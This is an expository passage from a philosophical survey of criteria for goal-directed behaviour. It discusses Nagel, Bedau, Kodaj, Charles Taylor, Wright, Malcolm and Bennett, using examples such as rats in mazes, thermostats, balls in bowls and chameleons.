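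Another version requires whatever deflects the system to be independent of whatever restores it. But in a system that works properly, the restoring factor balances the deflecting one, so they are not independent. Nagel, responding to Woodfield, set aside any balance that the system itself brings about. A governor balances the engine's speed only because someone has connected the two, and without the connection they are independent. Bedau replies that a bowl is a structure too. If someone shatters it, nothing returns the marble to the centre, so an intact bowl brings about the balance much as the governor's connection does.

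Nagel could point out that a disconnected governor still has arms that can take any position, whereas shattering the bowl abolishes the restoring force. But the laws of motion fix that force only for a bowl of a given shape, and in a steeper or shallower bowl the force at the same displacement would be different. Bedau's objection therefore seems to succeed against this version.

Nagel may have a better defence in the words "at the same moment". While the governor is connected, someone can push its arms outwards, and for an instant the engine runs at its old speed with the arms in a new position. An animal's blood may already contain too much water while its kidneys are still working at the old rate. The ball's position can't change in this way while the restoring force stays the same, because in an unchanged bowl the position determines the force at that instant. Read this way, the condition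 excludes the ball and admits the blood and the steam engine.

But the criterion still counts too many systems as goal-directed. An island might have foxes and rabbits. Foxes multiply when rabbits are plentiful, and then eat more rabbits. If a shortage of grass also limits the rabbits, both populations may settle at steady numbers and return to them after a bad winter. On any given day, almost any number of rabbits is compatible with almost any number of foxes. Yet few people would say the island has the goal of keeping its rabbits at a steady number.

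Nagel's condition also creates a problem for anyone who wants a behaviourist criterion, because two systems could behave alike in every circumstance while only one of them had a goal. Suppes notes that Nagel made independence relative to the known laws of nature and found this acceptable. According to a passage that Bedau quotes, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed if the relation between the governor and the engine's speed were itself a law of nature, even though the engine would behave exactly as before. Nagel had observed in 1961 that people once classed falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed and stopped doing so when physics improved. He left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

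### Negative feedback

A more concrete proposal is that goal-directed systems work by negative feedback, as a torpedo does when it corrects its course. A thermostat likewise switches the heating on, and the resulting warmth eventually makes it switch the heating off. Tugby thinks this proposal and Nagel's support each other. It is hard to find a negative feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent, so feedback may be one mechanism through which systems satisfy Nagel's condition.

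Tugby also says that balls in bowls and pendulums are clearly not feedback mechanisms, but that depends on how one describes them. The ball's displacement produces a force, the force reduces the displacement, and the smaller displacement produces a smaller force. An engineer could easily draw this as a loop. But the ball has no separate part that detects where it is and controls something that moves it. A thermostat has such a part, often a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. If feedback requires a detector, the ball is not a feedback mechanism, and presumably neither is the island.

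A complex causal mechanism cannot take the place of a detector in making a system goal-directed. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that in a goal-directed system the causal connection between the deflection and the restoring response must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with an absurd pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the temperature of the rubber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of the pendulum's movements are complex and indirect, but it still has no goal.

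An observer who sees only the behaviour may be unable to tell whether a system has a detector. Suppose two closed boxes each have a pointer that returns to zero after every push, but one contains a spring and the other a sensor and motor that imitate the spring perfectly. If having a goal requires a detector, only the box with the motor has a goal, although no push would reveal the difference. Requiring a detector may be correct, but it means giving up the idea that only the pattern of behaviour matters.

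Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's causal workings will exclude the marble, and that it lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ in which something like a marble rests in something like a bowl. The marble moves as before, but its return to the bottom is now good for the animal, and the organ is part of a goal-directed system. Kodaj objects that people can pursue goals of no value, like a man who sets out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no particular reason. Bedau allows for goals that someone merely believes or intends to be valuable, but the man need not believe or intend his counting to be valuable.

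### A goal to a very low degree

One can also accept that the ball has a goal. Tugby suggests that it may be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. He suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, since in 1950 they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. Levin and Resnik (2026) also take a graded view in *Mind Everywhere*. They hold that the most advanced pursuit of goals involves conscious, deliberate action, while less advanced forms need only persistence and plasticity, and they count a household thermostat as an agent.

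Nagel's worry that the concept would become superfluous is not decisive, because every object has a temperature and it is still useful to say that one is hotter than another. Bedau also objects that judging by behaviour would assign the wrong goal to a system that malfunctions. If a faulty thermostat held a room at 26 degrees when its dial was at 20, its goal would be counted as 26. Behaviourists can probably accept this, because they already deny that a designer's intentions determine a machine's goal.

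It is harder to find a scale on which the ball scores low. *P* and *Q* do not work because the ball scores 1 on both. Tugby points out that the ball returns only in a narrow range of circumstances. If someone takes it out of the bowl, it does nothing to get back in. But the ball and the missile each cope with some disturbances that would stop the other. A power failure, for example, would stop the missile but not the ball. Since neither range contains the other, comparing them would mean counting disturbances, and the ball copes with endlessly many pushes, each requiring a slightly different path back.

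It would be better to count kinds of disturbance. The ball copes with pushes, which are all much the same, whereas a missile can cope with crosswinds, a turning target and perhaps a damaged fin. This gives the ball the low rank that Tugby wants, but it requires sorting disturbances into kinds, and people may disagree about that as easily as about how to count starting conditions.

### Barriers

Kodaj denies that the ball has a goal. On his definition, a thing has the goal of reaching a state if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. Garson had objected that the ball meets this definition because it can adjust its path when it meets obstacles. Kodaj grants that the ball is plastic but replies that it is obviously not persistent. If someone fixes barriers to the inside of the bowl, like a maze, the ball gets stuck on the way down, whereas a rat would climb over the barriers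 or find another route.

This reply has the great advantage of relying on behaviour alone, and anyone can test it. It also distinguishes rats from the ball, because a rat can move away from the food to get round a wall, while a ball at rest never starts to roll uphill. Oddly, Lee and McShea's measure of persistence can lower the rat's score for using this ability. If the rat takes three steps away from the food and then five towards it, its *P* is 0.25 when *R* is 0.5, while the ball that rolls straight down scores 1. A researcher could correct this by measuring distance along the open routes instead of in a straight line.

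However, the barriers show less than Kodaj claims. Persistence is relative to a range of disturbances, and the ball compensates for pushes even though it cannot get past a wall. Even a rat will not reach food outside a sealed box. To conclude that the ball is not persistent at all, we would need a reason to count barriers as disturbances but not pushes. Without such a reason, the ball is persistent within a narrow range, as those who give it a very low degree of goal-directedness already say.

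Kodaj also argues that neither gravity nor a waterfall counts as persistent. The Sun attracts the Earth whatever anyone puts between them, but since nothing can obstruct gravity, he says, it can overcome obstacles only in an empty sense, and his definition requires more than that. As for the waterfall, he says that if someone builds a dam at the edge of the cliff, the water will not flow round it to reach the pool below.

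The answer about the waterfall is less convincing. Water collects behind a dam and rises until it spills over the top or through the lowest gap in the surrounding hills. It may not end up in that particular pool, but suppose the outcome is the sea instead. River water reaches the sea from many sources, and when a barrier disturbs its course, it often gets there by another. It therefore seems both plastic and persistent by Kodaj's definition. The definition concerns only whether the water gets round the dam, not how, so it is no objection that each drop moves only as gravity and the surrounding water push it.

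A behaviourist should probably treat barriers as one important kind of disturbance among several. The ball then ranks low because it recovers from pushes and little else. Rivers rank somewhat higher, which is awkward, but perhaps less awkward than having to look inside a system before deciding whether it has a goal.

### Goals without persistence

Some critics have argued that a system can have a goal without being plastic and persistent. Tugby cites two alleged counterexamples, one from Woodfield about cuttlefish and one from the philosopher Douglas Ehring about a lottery.

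Cuttlefish might cause trouble for the persistence criterion. A cuttlefish catches a prawn by shooting out two long tentacles, and the strike is over in a few hundredths of a second, too fast to correct. If the prawn darts away just after the strike begins, the tentacles miss. The strike is not persistent, yet it is hard to deny that the cuttlefish was trying to catch the prawn. A behaviourist can reply that the hunt as a whole is persistent, because the cuttlefish turns to face the prawn and adjusts its distance before striking, and may try again after a miss. The strike is also plastic, since the cuttlefish aims it differently at prawns in different places.

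Lotteries are harder to deal with. Someone who buys a single ticket usually has the goal of winning, but once they have the ticket, they cannot compensate if the machine is about to release the wrong number. The purchase also isn't plastic with respect to winning in any interesting sense, because it leads to a win only if one particular combination comes up, and the buyer does the same thing whether it comes up or not.

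The lottery ticket buyer's behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to having a ticket, rather than winning. If the nearest shop is closed, they go to another, and if they have left their money at home, they go back for it. A behaviourist criterion would therefore identify the goal as having a ticket. This seems wrong, since the same person would make no effort to get a ticket for a draw that had already taken place.

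## Charles Taylor on behaviour that occurs because an end requires it

Charles Taylor's account in *The Explanation of Behaviour* centres on the claim that behaviour is directed at an end when it occurs because the end requires it. The lottery ticket buyer's effort depends on their end in this way, since they make an effort only if a ticket can still help them win.

Charles Taylor's main target was behaviourist psychology, the school that tried to explain what animals and people do by laws connecting stimuli with responses. A behaviourist criterion for having a goal restricts only the facts one may use to decide whether something has a goal. Behaviourist psychologists also restricted the laws one may use to explain behaviour, and many of them wanted no law that mentioned a goal. Taylor thought they were wrong to exclude such laws, but he agreed that purposes show in behaviour.

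### A law that mentions the end

Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, quotes the central definition. *G* is the goal, *B* is the behaviour that we want to explain, and *S* is the state of affairs just before *B*, including both the animal and its surroundings. The explanation of *B* is that *S* "was such that it required *B* for *G* to come about". Behind this explanation stands a general law, which we can call a teleological law:

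Whenever *S* is such that *B* is required for *G*, *B* occurs.

Suppose a rat stands at a fork where both paths lead to food, but the left path is blocked. The rat will eat only if it goes right, so the teleological law predicts that it will go right. If the experimenter moves the block to the right path, the law predicts that the rat will go left. A stimulus-response law would connect each turn with some feature of the stimulus, such as a smell. The teleological law instead groups situations by what the rat must do to get food, and situations in the same group may look and smell quite different.

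The law is too easy to satisfy. A heater that is always on heats whenever heating is required to bring the room up to twenty degrees, but it would heat just as much if the room were already at thirty. Taylor's definition excludes this heater because the requirement has to explain the behaviour, and here it makes no difference. The law therefore needs a second condition, that *B* does not occur, or at least occurs less often, when the end doesn't require it. A working thermostat meets both conditions, as does Russell's overturned beetle, which stops struggling once it has something to cling to.

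The law also has a problem when the end is out of reach. If both paths are closed, the rat will not get the food without going left, because it will not get the food at all. The same is true of going right and of standing on its hind legs. Read strictly, the law then predicts that the rat will do everything at once. Ayers quotes another sentence in which Charles Taylor describes the situation as one where the behaviour "would bring about the end in question". This removes the difficulty, since nothing the rat does in the closed maze would bring about eating. But it also replaces a necessary condition with a sufficient one, and when there is more than one way to the food, going left can be sufficient for getting it without being necessary.

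### Observing what a situation requires

An observer can tell what a situation requires by looking at the maze, without knowing anything about the rat's mind. If only the right path is open and the rat keeps running into the block on the left, the teleological law is false of this rat, or true only over a narrower range of mazes. Charles Taylor therefore counted teleological laws as empirical. According to Ayers, he also counted them as causal, because the earlier situation, rather than any future event, brings about the behaviour. He denied only that they are mechanistic, since mechanistic laws are stated without reference to goals.

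Charles Taylor also answered the charge that purposes are hidden entities. He thought behaviourist psychologists had reached it by assuming that every cause is an earlier event that produces a later one, so a purpose that explains behaviour must be one more such event. Since nobody observes this event among the other causes, they concluded that it must be unobservable and must somehow interact with them. Nobody could test such a claim, so they thought science should ignore purposes. Taylor called this result a "self-induced illusion of necessity", because it follows only if purposes have to be extra events. On his account, saying that the rat's purpose is food means that its movements depend on what getting food requires, and nothing has to come between the open path and the rat's turn.

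So far, Taylor's account is close to Braithwaite's and Nagel's. If a rat's behaviour follows Taylor's law with food as the end, the rat will reach the food in each of several mazes that have only one route, so its behaviour is plastic. If someone closes a path during a run and another remains open, the situation now requires a different turn, and a rat that makes that turn is persistent.

The law adds the claim that the behaviour occurs because the end requires it. A variancy does not depend on what the animal does on the way to the end, which is why the sleeping rat scored so well for being somewhere in the maze. Being in the maze did not require the rat to sleep or to do anything else in particular, so its behaviour does not meet the law's condition. The law also explains why a rat turned left at a given moment, and it can predict the turn in a maze the rat has never seen. But it does not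 determine which end the rat has if two ends require exactly the same behaviour, as drinking the milk and reaching the unmarked spot did.

### Two open paths

Now suppose the experimenter takes the block away, so that both paths lead to the food. The rat goes left and eats. Getting the food did not require it to go left, because it could have gone right. The law therefore doesn't explain why the rat went left, although it seems obvious that it did so to get the food. This is awkward for an account of goals, because plasticity leads us to expect more than one way to an end.

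Charles Taylor allowed for such cases by distinguishing two forms of explanation, which Ayers describes as weaker and stronger. In the weaker form, the goal only partly explains what the animal did, because the animal had alternatives. In the stronger form, the goal includes the route. Ayers gives the example of someone who reaches into a basket containing an apple, an orange and a banana. If they take the apple, the purpose of getting something to eat only partly explains the choice. But if they have agreed not to eat any more apples and oranges and they take the banana, their purpose may be to get a banana, which requires taking the banana.

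According to Ayers, Charles Taylor thought the stronger form more applicable to animals and people. That form works in the fruit example because the agreement is evidence of a narrower purpose, apart from what the person then takes. The rat at the fork has made no agreement, but an experimenter could close the left path and see whether the rat loses interest. If it goes right instead, its goal was not to reach the food by the left path. Without such a test, an observer could rename the goal after every run and the explanation would never fail. The weaker form suits the rat better because reaching the food required it to take one of the two paths, and it did.

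Jonathan Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, based his theory on Charles Taylor's book but did not use the word "required". An animal has what he calls an instrumental property, *A/G*, if its build and circumstances are such that doing *A* in the near future would lead to its being *G* a little later. The rat at the fork is going-left/eating whenever the left path is open. On this definition, the act has to be sufficient for the end, but not necessary. Teleological explanation then depends on a reliable generalisation that, for any act *a*, the animal does *a* whenever it is *a/G* and physically able to do *a*. An animal with eating as its goal will kill when it is killing/eating and climb when it is climbing/eating.

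With both paths open, the rat is both going-left/eating and going-right/eating. The property therefore gives its left turn the connection with food that the word "required" ruled out. But the generalisation covers any act that would lead to eating, so it implies that the rat should go left and should also go right, which it can't do at once. The condition about physical ability doesn't solve this, because the rat is able to take either path.

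A later form avoids this. In Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the pattern is that there is some kind of movement such that the animal has sensory evidence that a movement of this kind will get it *G*, and it makes one. A rat that takes either path fits this description. Leaving the matter of evidence aside for the moment, the three versions make the following predictions for one hungry rat:

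| Open paths | It does what food requires | It does every act that would bring food | It does some act that would bring food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left |
| Right only | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Both | No prediction about which way it goes | Goes both ways | Goes left or right |
| Neither | Does everything, on a strict reading | No prediction | No prediction |

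The last version is the most plausible, although it cannot explain why the rat went left rather than right. That seems acceptable, because the rat may have a habit of turning left that has little to do with its goal.

The reference to evidence deals with a different problem. Bennett points out that, for any animal and any goal, he could arrange things so that the animal gets what it wants if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. No animal will do this unless it learns of the arrangement. A law that animals do whatever would in fact bring them food is therefore false of every actual animal, so Bennett restricts it to cases in which the animal has the information. Ayers reports that Charles Taylor made a similar restriction, holding that for animate beings the goal must require the behaviour in the agent's view. The restriction fits the rats that usually took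 a shortcut only if they had walked it before. It also makes the test less direct, because an observer must judge what the animal has had a chance to find out, as well as which paths are open.

The word "required" works better for the lottery. Winning requires a ticket, but buying one will almost certainly not lead to a win, and the buyer has no evidence that it will. Of the two cases, Bennett's later version therefore covers only the fork, and Charles Taylor's definition only the lottery. A definition would cover both if the act only had to make the end more likely.

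### Wright's formula

Larry Wright's formula comes close to this. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes it to both Charles Taylor and Wright. Behaviour *B* occurs for the sake of *G* if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Going left tends to bring about eating whether or not the right path is also open, so the fork is not a counterexample. The lottery is not one either if "tends to" can mean merely that buying a ticket improves the chance of winning.

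The word "because" is essential. Running tends to wear down a rat's claws, but the rat doesn't run for that reason. An experimenter could check this by covering the floor with something soft. The rat would presumably run as before, whereas it would eventually stop if running no longer led to food. So although the formula describes a single piece of behaviour, testing it means varying the circumstances and seeing what the behaviour depends on. Charles Taylor's law requires the same comparison.

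The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected to the second condition, asking how a truth about what a thing does now could cause the thing to be there now. She proposed instead that it is there because earlier things of the same kind had that effect. Koons replies that the tendency is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such a fact can help cause present events. Millikan was concerned mainly with functions, and her amendment works for a rat that turns left because left turns have led to food before. It works less well for the rats that ran an almost optimal route on their first trial in a new layout, since that route had no history of success. Millikan's defenders could appeal to the history of some broader kind of behaviour, such as going round gaps, but they would then have to say how broad that kind may be.

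Koons also describes a natural process that fits the formula. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and the ice is there because the crevice has stayed open, so the ice seems to be there for the sake of keeping it open. Woodfield would exclude this case by requiring the effect to contribute to something's welfare, since ice has none. A teleological law excludes it more simply, because under such a law behaviour changes when the end requires something different. If the rock shifted so that the crevice would close unless the ice moved to the other end, the ice would stay where it was.

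### Whether the law is basic

The ball in the bowl passes the test that the ice fails, because it rolls whichever way reaching the bottom requires. Charles Taylor excludes the ball because of how its behaviour is explained, not because of the behaviour itself. He held that a law that explains events at one level may itself be explained at a deeper level. In his view, something really acts for a purpose if and only if the most basic explanation of its behaviour is teleological. The ball does not meet this condition, because the laws of motion explain every roll without reference to the bottom of the bowl as an end.

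Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, calls one law more basic than another if the second depends on the first but not the reverse. He imagines a law that going without food for a certain number of hours makes an animal hungry. Physiologists then discover that hunger follows whenever body tissue is in a certain chemical condition, which he calls cell-starvation. If fasting causes no hunger without cell-starvation, while cell-starvation causes hunger even without fasting, the law about cell-starvation is more basic, and we can use it to predict when the law about fasting will fail.

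By this definition, the law that a torpedo turns whichever way is required to hit its target is not basic. It holds only while the sensor and rudder work, and the laws of electricity and mechanics explain why it holds and why it fails if a cable breaks. Charles Taylor drew the same conclusion about a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. He thought that if laws like those of electricity and mechanics explained human behaviour, our ordinary concepts of action would apply to us only with a change of meaning.

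Charles Taylor and Braithwaite could agree about what a rat would do in every maze and still disagree about whether it was acting for a purpose. Suppose physiologists explained each of its turns from the state of its nerves. Braithwaite would still accept "it turned left to get to the food" as true, as a convenient summary of the causal facts. For Charles Taylor, the discovery would show that the rat had not been acting for a purpose in the full sense, however well its turns had matched what the food required.

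Charles Taylor's account is therefore only partly behaviourist. Anyone watching the rat can check the pattern in its behaviour, but not whether a deeper law explains that pattern. Nagel's requirement of independent variables had a similar consequence, because it too made having a goal depend on the laws of nature. Taylor accepted that the question of a deeper law could be conclusively settled in only one direction, presumably because deriving the teleological law from mechanistic ones would settle it, while failing to find a derivation would not show that none exists. In 1964 he thought the evidence insufficient for a verdict, though he counted insight and improvisation in animals and people against the stimulus-response theories of the day.

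Malcolm, following Charles Taylor, argued that no discovery about nerves could be more basic than the principles of purpose. His example is a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat back from a roof. If the man believes he has to climb the ladder to get his hat, and nothing prevents him, but he does not climb, then he did not really want the hat. Malcolm held that this is true because of what "want" means, so it cannot depend on facts about nerves.

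The argument is compatible with the claim that teleological laws are empirical, because it concerns a different statement. Perhaps it is true by meaning that an animal with food as its goal does what it takes to be necessary for getting food. But observation could show that this particular rat doesn't have that goal, and if it does, its nervous system may well explain why. So the argument doesn't show that the law about the rat is basic.

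Malcolm also thought that neuroscience could undermine explanations by purpose. He argued that a complete neural theory would leave the principles of purpose true but with nothing to apply to. If a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, and his nerves fully explain his movements, then on Malcolm's view he would have climbed it in exactly the same way without wanting the hat. One reply is that the want is a state of his nerves, so without it his nerves would have been different. Malcolm rejected this, partly because he thought it meaningless to try to discover whether an intention is located in the brain.

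Another reply doesn't require anyone to locate an intention. If the man's nerves would have made him climb the ladder even with his hat on the ground, he did not climb to get his hat. If they make him climb only when the hat is on the roof, his climbing depends on what getting the hat requires. His nerves explain this dependence without removing it. George Sher (1975), in *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation*, similarly concludes that even if Taylor's analysis were correct, it would not rule out that all actions are caused. He also thinks the analysis misses at least one aspect of our concept of purpose.

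### Noble and Mellor

In 1967 the physiologist Denis Noble published an objection to Charles Taylor's defence of teleology, and in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls the exchange that followed. He had taken Taylor's defence to imply that two states could differ in behaviour without any corresponding difference in the nerves, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist.

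Charles Taylor replied that he did not need a gap. Suppose that researchers match every behavioural state in a series, *B*1, *B*2 and *B*3, with a neural event, *E*1, *E*2 and *E*3. Only the behavioural series may show an explanatory pattern, while the neural series looks disordered. For example, a rat might go round one barrier, climb over another and dig under a third. These acts have in common that each was required to get the food. The neural events before them might have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the events before a rat runs away from a cat.

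Noble replied that in that case the dispute had become conceptual rather than empirical, and he still thinks so. He seems largely right. Once both sides accept that every act has a corresponding neural event, further measurements of the same kind will not settle whether a long list of dissimilar neural events counts as an explanation. The remaining empirical question is whether those events are really so dissimilar, since physiologists might find an unexpected common feature.

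The reply also defends less than Charles Taylor had claimed in the book. Even if the three neural events have nothing interesting in common, the laws of physiology might still explain each separately. Damage to the rat's nerves could then make the teleological law fail while the laws of physiology still held, so by Malcolm's definition the laws of physiology would be more basic. The reply defends only the claim that the teleological law shows a pattern that a neural description would leave out. Bennett requires little more than this, since he accepts a teleological generalisation where no single mechanistic one covers the same cases. Braithwaite could probably have accepted this claim too.

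In a later essay, *How is mechanism conceivable?* (1971), Charles Taylor asked whether a neurophysiological account of human behaviour has to be mechanistic. If the laws of the nervous system themselves referred to ends, a complete account of the nerves would not count against purpose. This is logically possible, but it makes his position depend on a kind of physiology very unlike the explanations engineers give of a torpedo.

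D. H. Mellor joined the dispute in 1968, arguing that Taylor's book contained two fallacies. Holborow (1970) replied in *Mind* with a one-page note, *Mellor's Mistakes about Taylor's The Explanation of Behaviour*.

### Skinner's rats

Charles Taylor's criticism was a bigger problem for some behaviourist psychologists than for others. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to a new stimulus because it has repeatedly occurred with one the animal already responds to, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has often come with food. In operant conditioning, which B. F. Skinner studied, behaviour becomes more frequent because of its results. A rat in one of Skinner's boxes presses a bar, food arrives, and the rat presses more often.

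Skinner wrote that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism*, used Charles Taylor's analysis to assess this remark. He argued that the analysis gives the remark fairly limited support and clarifies the difference between operant and classical conditioning. He also argued that it undercuts Taylor's charge that behaviourist research is mechanistic in general.

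Operant psychology might look teleological for two reasons. As Ayers notes, the response psychologists record in a Skinner box is a bar press, not a particular movement. The rat may use its left paw, its right paw or its nose. These movements share an effect, so the description of the behaviour already mentions something the behaviour brings about. The rat also presses because pressing produces food, which is very nearly Wright's second condition.

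Operant psychologists explain a rat's bar presses by the food that followed earlier presses, as in Millikan's version of the formula, while Charles Taylor's law explains them by what getting food requires now. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the bar, so that food comes only when the rat pulls a chain. If past rewards control the behaviour, the rat will go on pressing for a while and switch gradually as pulling the chain brings food. But a delay would not refute the teleological law, because the rat may not yet have learned that the chain now brings food. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to let the rat learn what the chain does without rewarding it for pulling, then see whether it pulls the chain the first time it needs to.

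## Why several routes to one outcome are evidence of a goal

If a rat gets food by pulling a chain the first time it needs to, it might only have been lucky. The evidence that it was after food would be stronger if it also pressed a bar, climbed a ladder and dug through sawdust, each when only that action would work. Most people find this persuasive, but inferring a goal from several routes takes an argument, since a ball also reaches the bottom of a bowl by several routes.

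### The argument from coincidence

The argument has three premises:

1. The system reaches the same outcome in several conditions, although its movements differ from one condition to the next.
2. If a separate mechanism produced each route, and these mechanisms had nothing to do with one another, it would be a coincidence that every route led to the same outcome.
3. The hypothesis that the outcome is the system's goal covers all the routes, and it predicts that the system will find new ones when the conditions change.

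Other things being equal, evidence favours a hypothesis that leads us to expect it over one that makes it a coincidence. Reaching the same outcome by several routes is therefore evidence that the outcome is a goal.

Anyone can check the first premise by watching the runs, but the observer should name the outcome before they begin. Any set of runs has some result in common, such as the rat ending up on the floor of the maze, so an observer who looks for a shared result afterwards is sure to find one.

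The third premise makes the goal hypothesis testable. If a rat sits down in front of a newly closed passage when another route to the food is open, its behaviour counts against the hypothesis.

### How strong the evidence is

Some invented numbers show how much difference several routes can make. Suppose a maze has four corners, with food in one of them, and a rat ends up at the food in each of eight conditions. On the rival hypothesis, the rat has no goal and is equally likely to finish in any corner, so it has a chance of 1/4 of reaching the food in each condition. The goal hypothesis gives it a chance of 0.9, which leaves room for mistakes. If the conditions are independent, meaning that success in one does not make success in another any more or less likely on either hypothesis, we can multiply the chances:

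- Goal hypothesis: 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43
- Rival hypothesis: (1/4)⁸ ≈ 0.000015

The evidence favours the goal by about 28,000 to 1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 3.6 and each failure divides it by 7.5, so even six successes and two failures would favour the goal by about 39 to 1. An observer who did not choose the corner beforehand, and would have been just as impressed by eight runs to any other corner, should lower the ratio to about 7,000 to 1.

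Now suppose that the eight conditions are nearly identical. The rat starts from the same entrance each time, with the same passage closed, and perhaps the air is slightly warmer on some runs. A rat without a goal might have a fixed routine that has a 1/4 chance of leading to the food. If the routine leads there once, it will do so on all eight runs. The eight successes then count as one and favour the goal by only 3.6 to 1, and more runs of the same kind would not change that ratio.

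The number of trials matters very little unless the conditions vary. Repetition can show that a success was not a fluke, but a rat with a fixed routine will pass that test as easily as a rat with a goal.

These ratios compare two hypotheses but do not give the probability of either. Someone who initially thought the goal hypothesis a thousand times less probable than its rival would think it 28 times more probable after eight varied successes, but would still think it nearly 280 times less probable if the eight were near copies.

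Whether two conditions count as near copies depends on which rival hypothesis the observer wants to rule out. When Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish offered rats a fan of new paths, the only light in the room came from a five-watt bulb six inches behind the food box. Williams reports that critics argued the rats had simply responded to the light. If the bulb is always next to the food, "the rat is after the food" and "the rat runs towards the light" make the same prediction for every starting place and every path. All those conditions are then copies of one another for testing the light hypothesis, and the experimenter would have to move the bulb to tell the two hypotheses apart.

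### Many mechanisms and one goal

Someone who believes in separate mechanisms can propose that the rat has eight habits, one for each condition, and that each leads to the food. This is a better rival to the goal hypothesis than pure chance. It makes all eight successes certain, while their probability under the goal hypothesis was 0.43, so it fits the evidence slightly better.

However, it is then a coincidence that the rat's eight habits all lead to the food. If each habit could as easily have led to any of the four corners, the chance that all eight would lead to the food is about 1 in 65,000. We also can't predict from the eight habits what the rat will do in a ninth condition, whereas the goal hypothesis predicts that it will still reach the food.

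Yet the rat may have kept each of these habits because it led to food, or may have inherited them because they got its ancestors fed. Bennett argues that an animal with a goal is a cluster of many mechanisms that together make it detect ways of reaching an outcome and take them. On this view, we should expect to find separate mechanisms inside a rat with a goal. The second premise is evidence only against mechanisms that lead to the same outcome by accident.

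His example of an accident is a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities. They happen to be exactly the cities he knows with ward systems of government, but he hates each for a different reason. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of all forty, but it doesn't explain why he hates any of them and gives us no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he visits. An animal could in principle be like Joe if a single, astronomically unlikely mutation gave it dozens of mechanisms for getting food. Seeing some of them at work would then give us no reason to expect others.

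A shared cause is therefore not enough, since the mutation is also a shared cause. Bennett requires a cause that explains why the animal has many mechanisms that lead to food, whichever mechanisms those are. Natural selection, a designer, or the animal's own ability to learn from its successes and failures could each be such a cause. If selection has favoured twenty ways of getting food because they got food, it has probably favoured a twenty-first that nobody has seen yet. An animal's ability to learn gives us a different reason to expect new routes, but only routes it could have learned from its experience.

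This makes the third premise depend on more than behaviour. Bennett accepts that an observer could find out what an animal wants without knowing about its evolution. But he thinks that if the pattern came about by accident, saying that the animal has the goal would not explain what it does. In practice, an observer rarely has to look into the animal's past to settle this, because an accident becomes less and less plausible as the rat keeps succeeding in conditions chosen to be unlike the earlier ones.

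### The chameleon and the fly

Even when an outcome's recurrence isn't a coincidence, it may not be evidence of a goal. If someone released the ball from eight points around the bowl, it would reach the bottom each time. The hypothesis that the ball has a goal would explain this far better than chance would. But gravity and the slope already lead us to expect the same result, so attributing a goal to the ball would explain nothing more.

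Bennett turns this thought into a general condition on goals. A system's behaviour must include a class of cases that a single goal unites and that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. He illustrates this with a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. Suppose that one mechanism controls the behaviour, so that a nearby fly triggers the tongue and the fly's position fixes the tongue's direction. The chameleon then has a large variancy, in Braithwaite's sense, for catching flies, because its tongue goes to a different place for each fly. But it fails Bennett's condition, because the mechanism covers every catch. Someone might explain a catch by saying that the chameleon wants to eat the fly and does what it thinks will get it. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" when they learn of the mechanism.

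He treats the thermostat the same way. We can say that it does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second description accounts for everything the thermostat does without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal.

An experimenter can look for a single mechanism by varying the conditions, again choosing the variations to test a particular rival explanation. Bennett imagines an animal that makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. To find out whether the animal is avoiding leopards or just responding to the smell, the experimenter should sometimes provide other evidence of a leopard, such as a sound, and sometimes make the usual movement ineffective. If the animal still gets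 away, perhaps after a few trials in which it can learn, the generalisation about leopards holds where the one about the smell fails.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that the creature meets the condition if it makes that one movement in response to many different sights, sounds and smells that have nothing in common except that they are evidence of a fly. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he doesn't find it intuitive that the creature is pursuing a goal. Two runs may therefore differ in a way that matters even if the animal moves identically in both, because it may have used different clues to find its way.

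### Knowing how it works

Every system with a goal presumably has some mechanism that produces its behaviour. Levin and Resnik say that this is guaranteed, whether the system is a person, a tissue or an ant colony. If discovering a mechanism were enough to rule out a goal, a complete physiology would rule out goals in every system.

Bennett's condition depends on whether a single mechanism is behind an animal's behaviour, not on whether anyone has discovered it. He gave this answer to Donald Davidson, who took him to mean that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs and desires when someone discovered such a mechanism. An animal that gets food by running, climbing, digging and keeping still uses many different muscles and responds to many kinds of clue. Even before we know how any of this works, we can reasonably believe that no single mechanism controls it all. If physiologists then described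 the mechanisms one by one, their list would leave out what the mechanisms had in common, as Charles Taylor argued against Noble.

Simpler systems, such as the thermostat, fail this test. A homing torpedo probably fails too, because one kind of signal from the target controls one kind of rudder movement. Bennett concludes that such systems do not have the goal. This seems too strong, because a description can be redundant and still be true, as "the room is warm" would be for someone who knew the speed of every molecule in it. It is safer to say, with Braithwaite, that for someone who knows how the torpedo works, the explanation by a goal is only shorthand.

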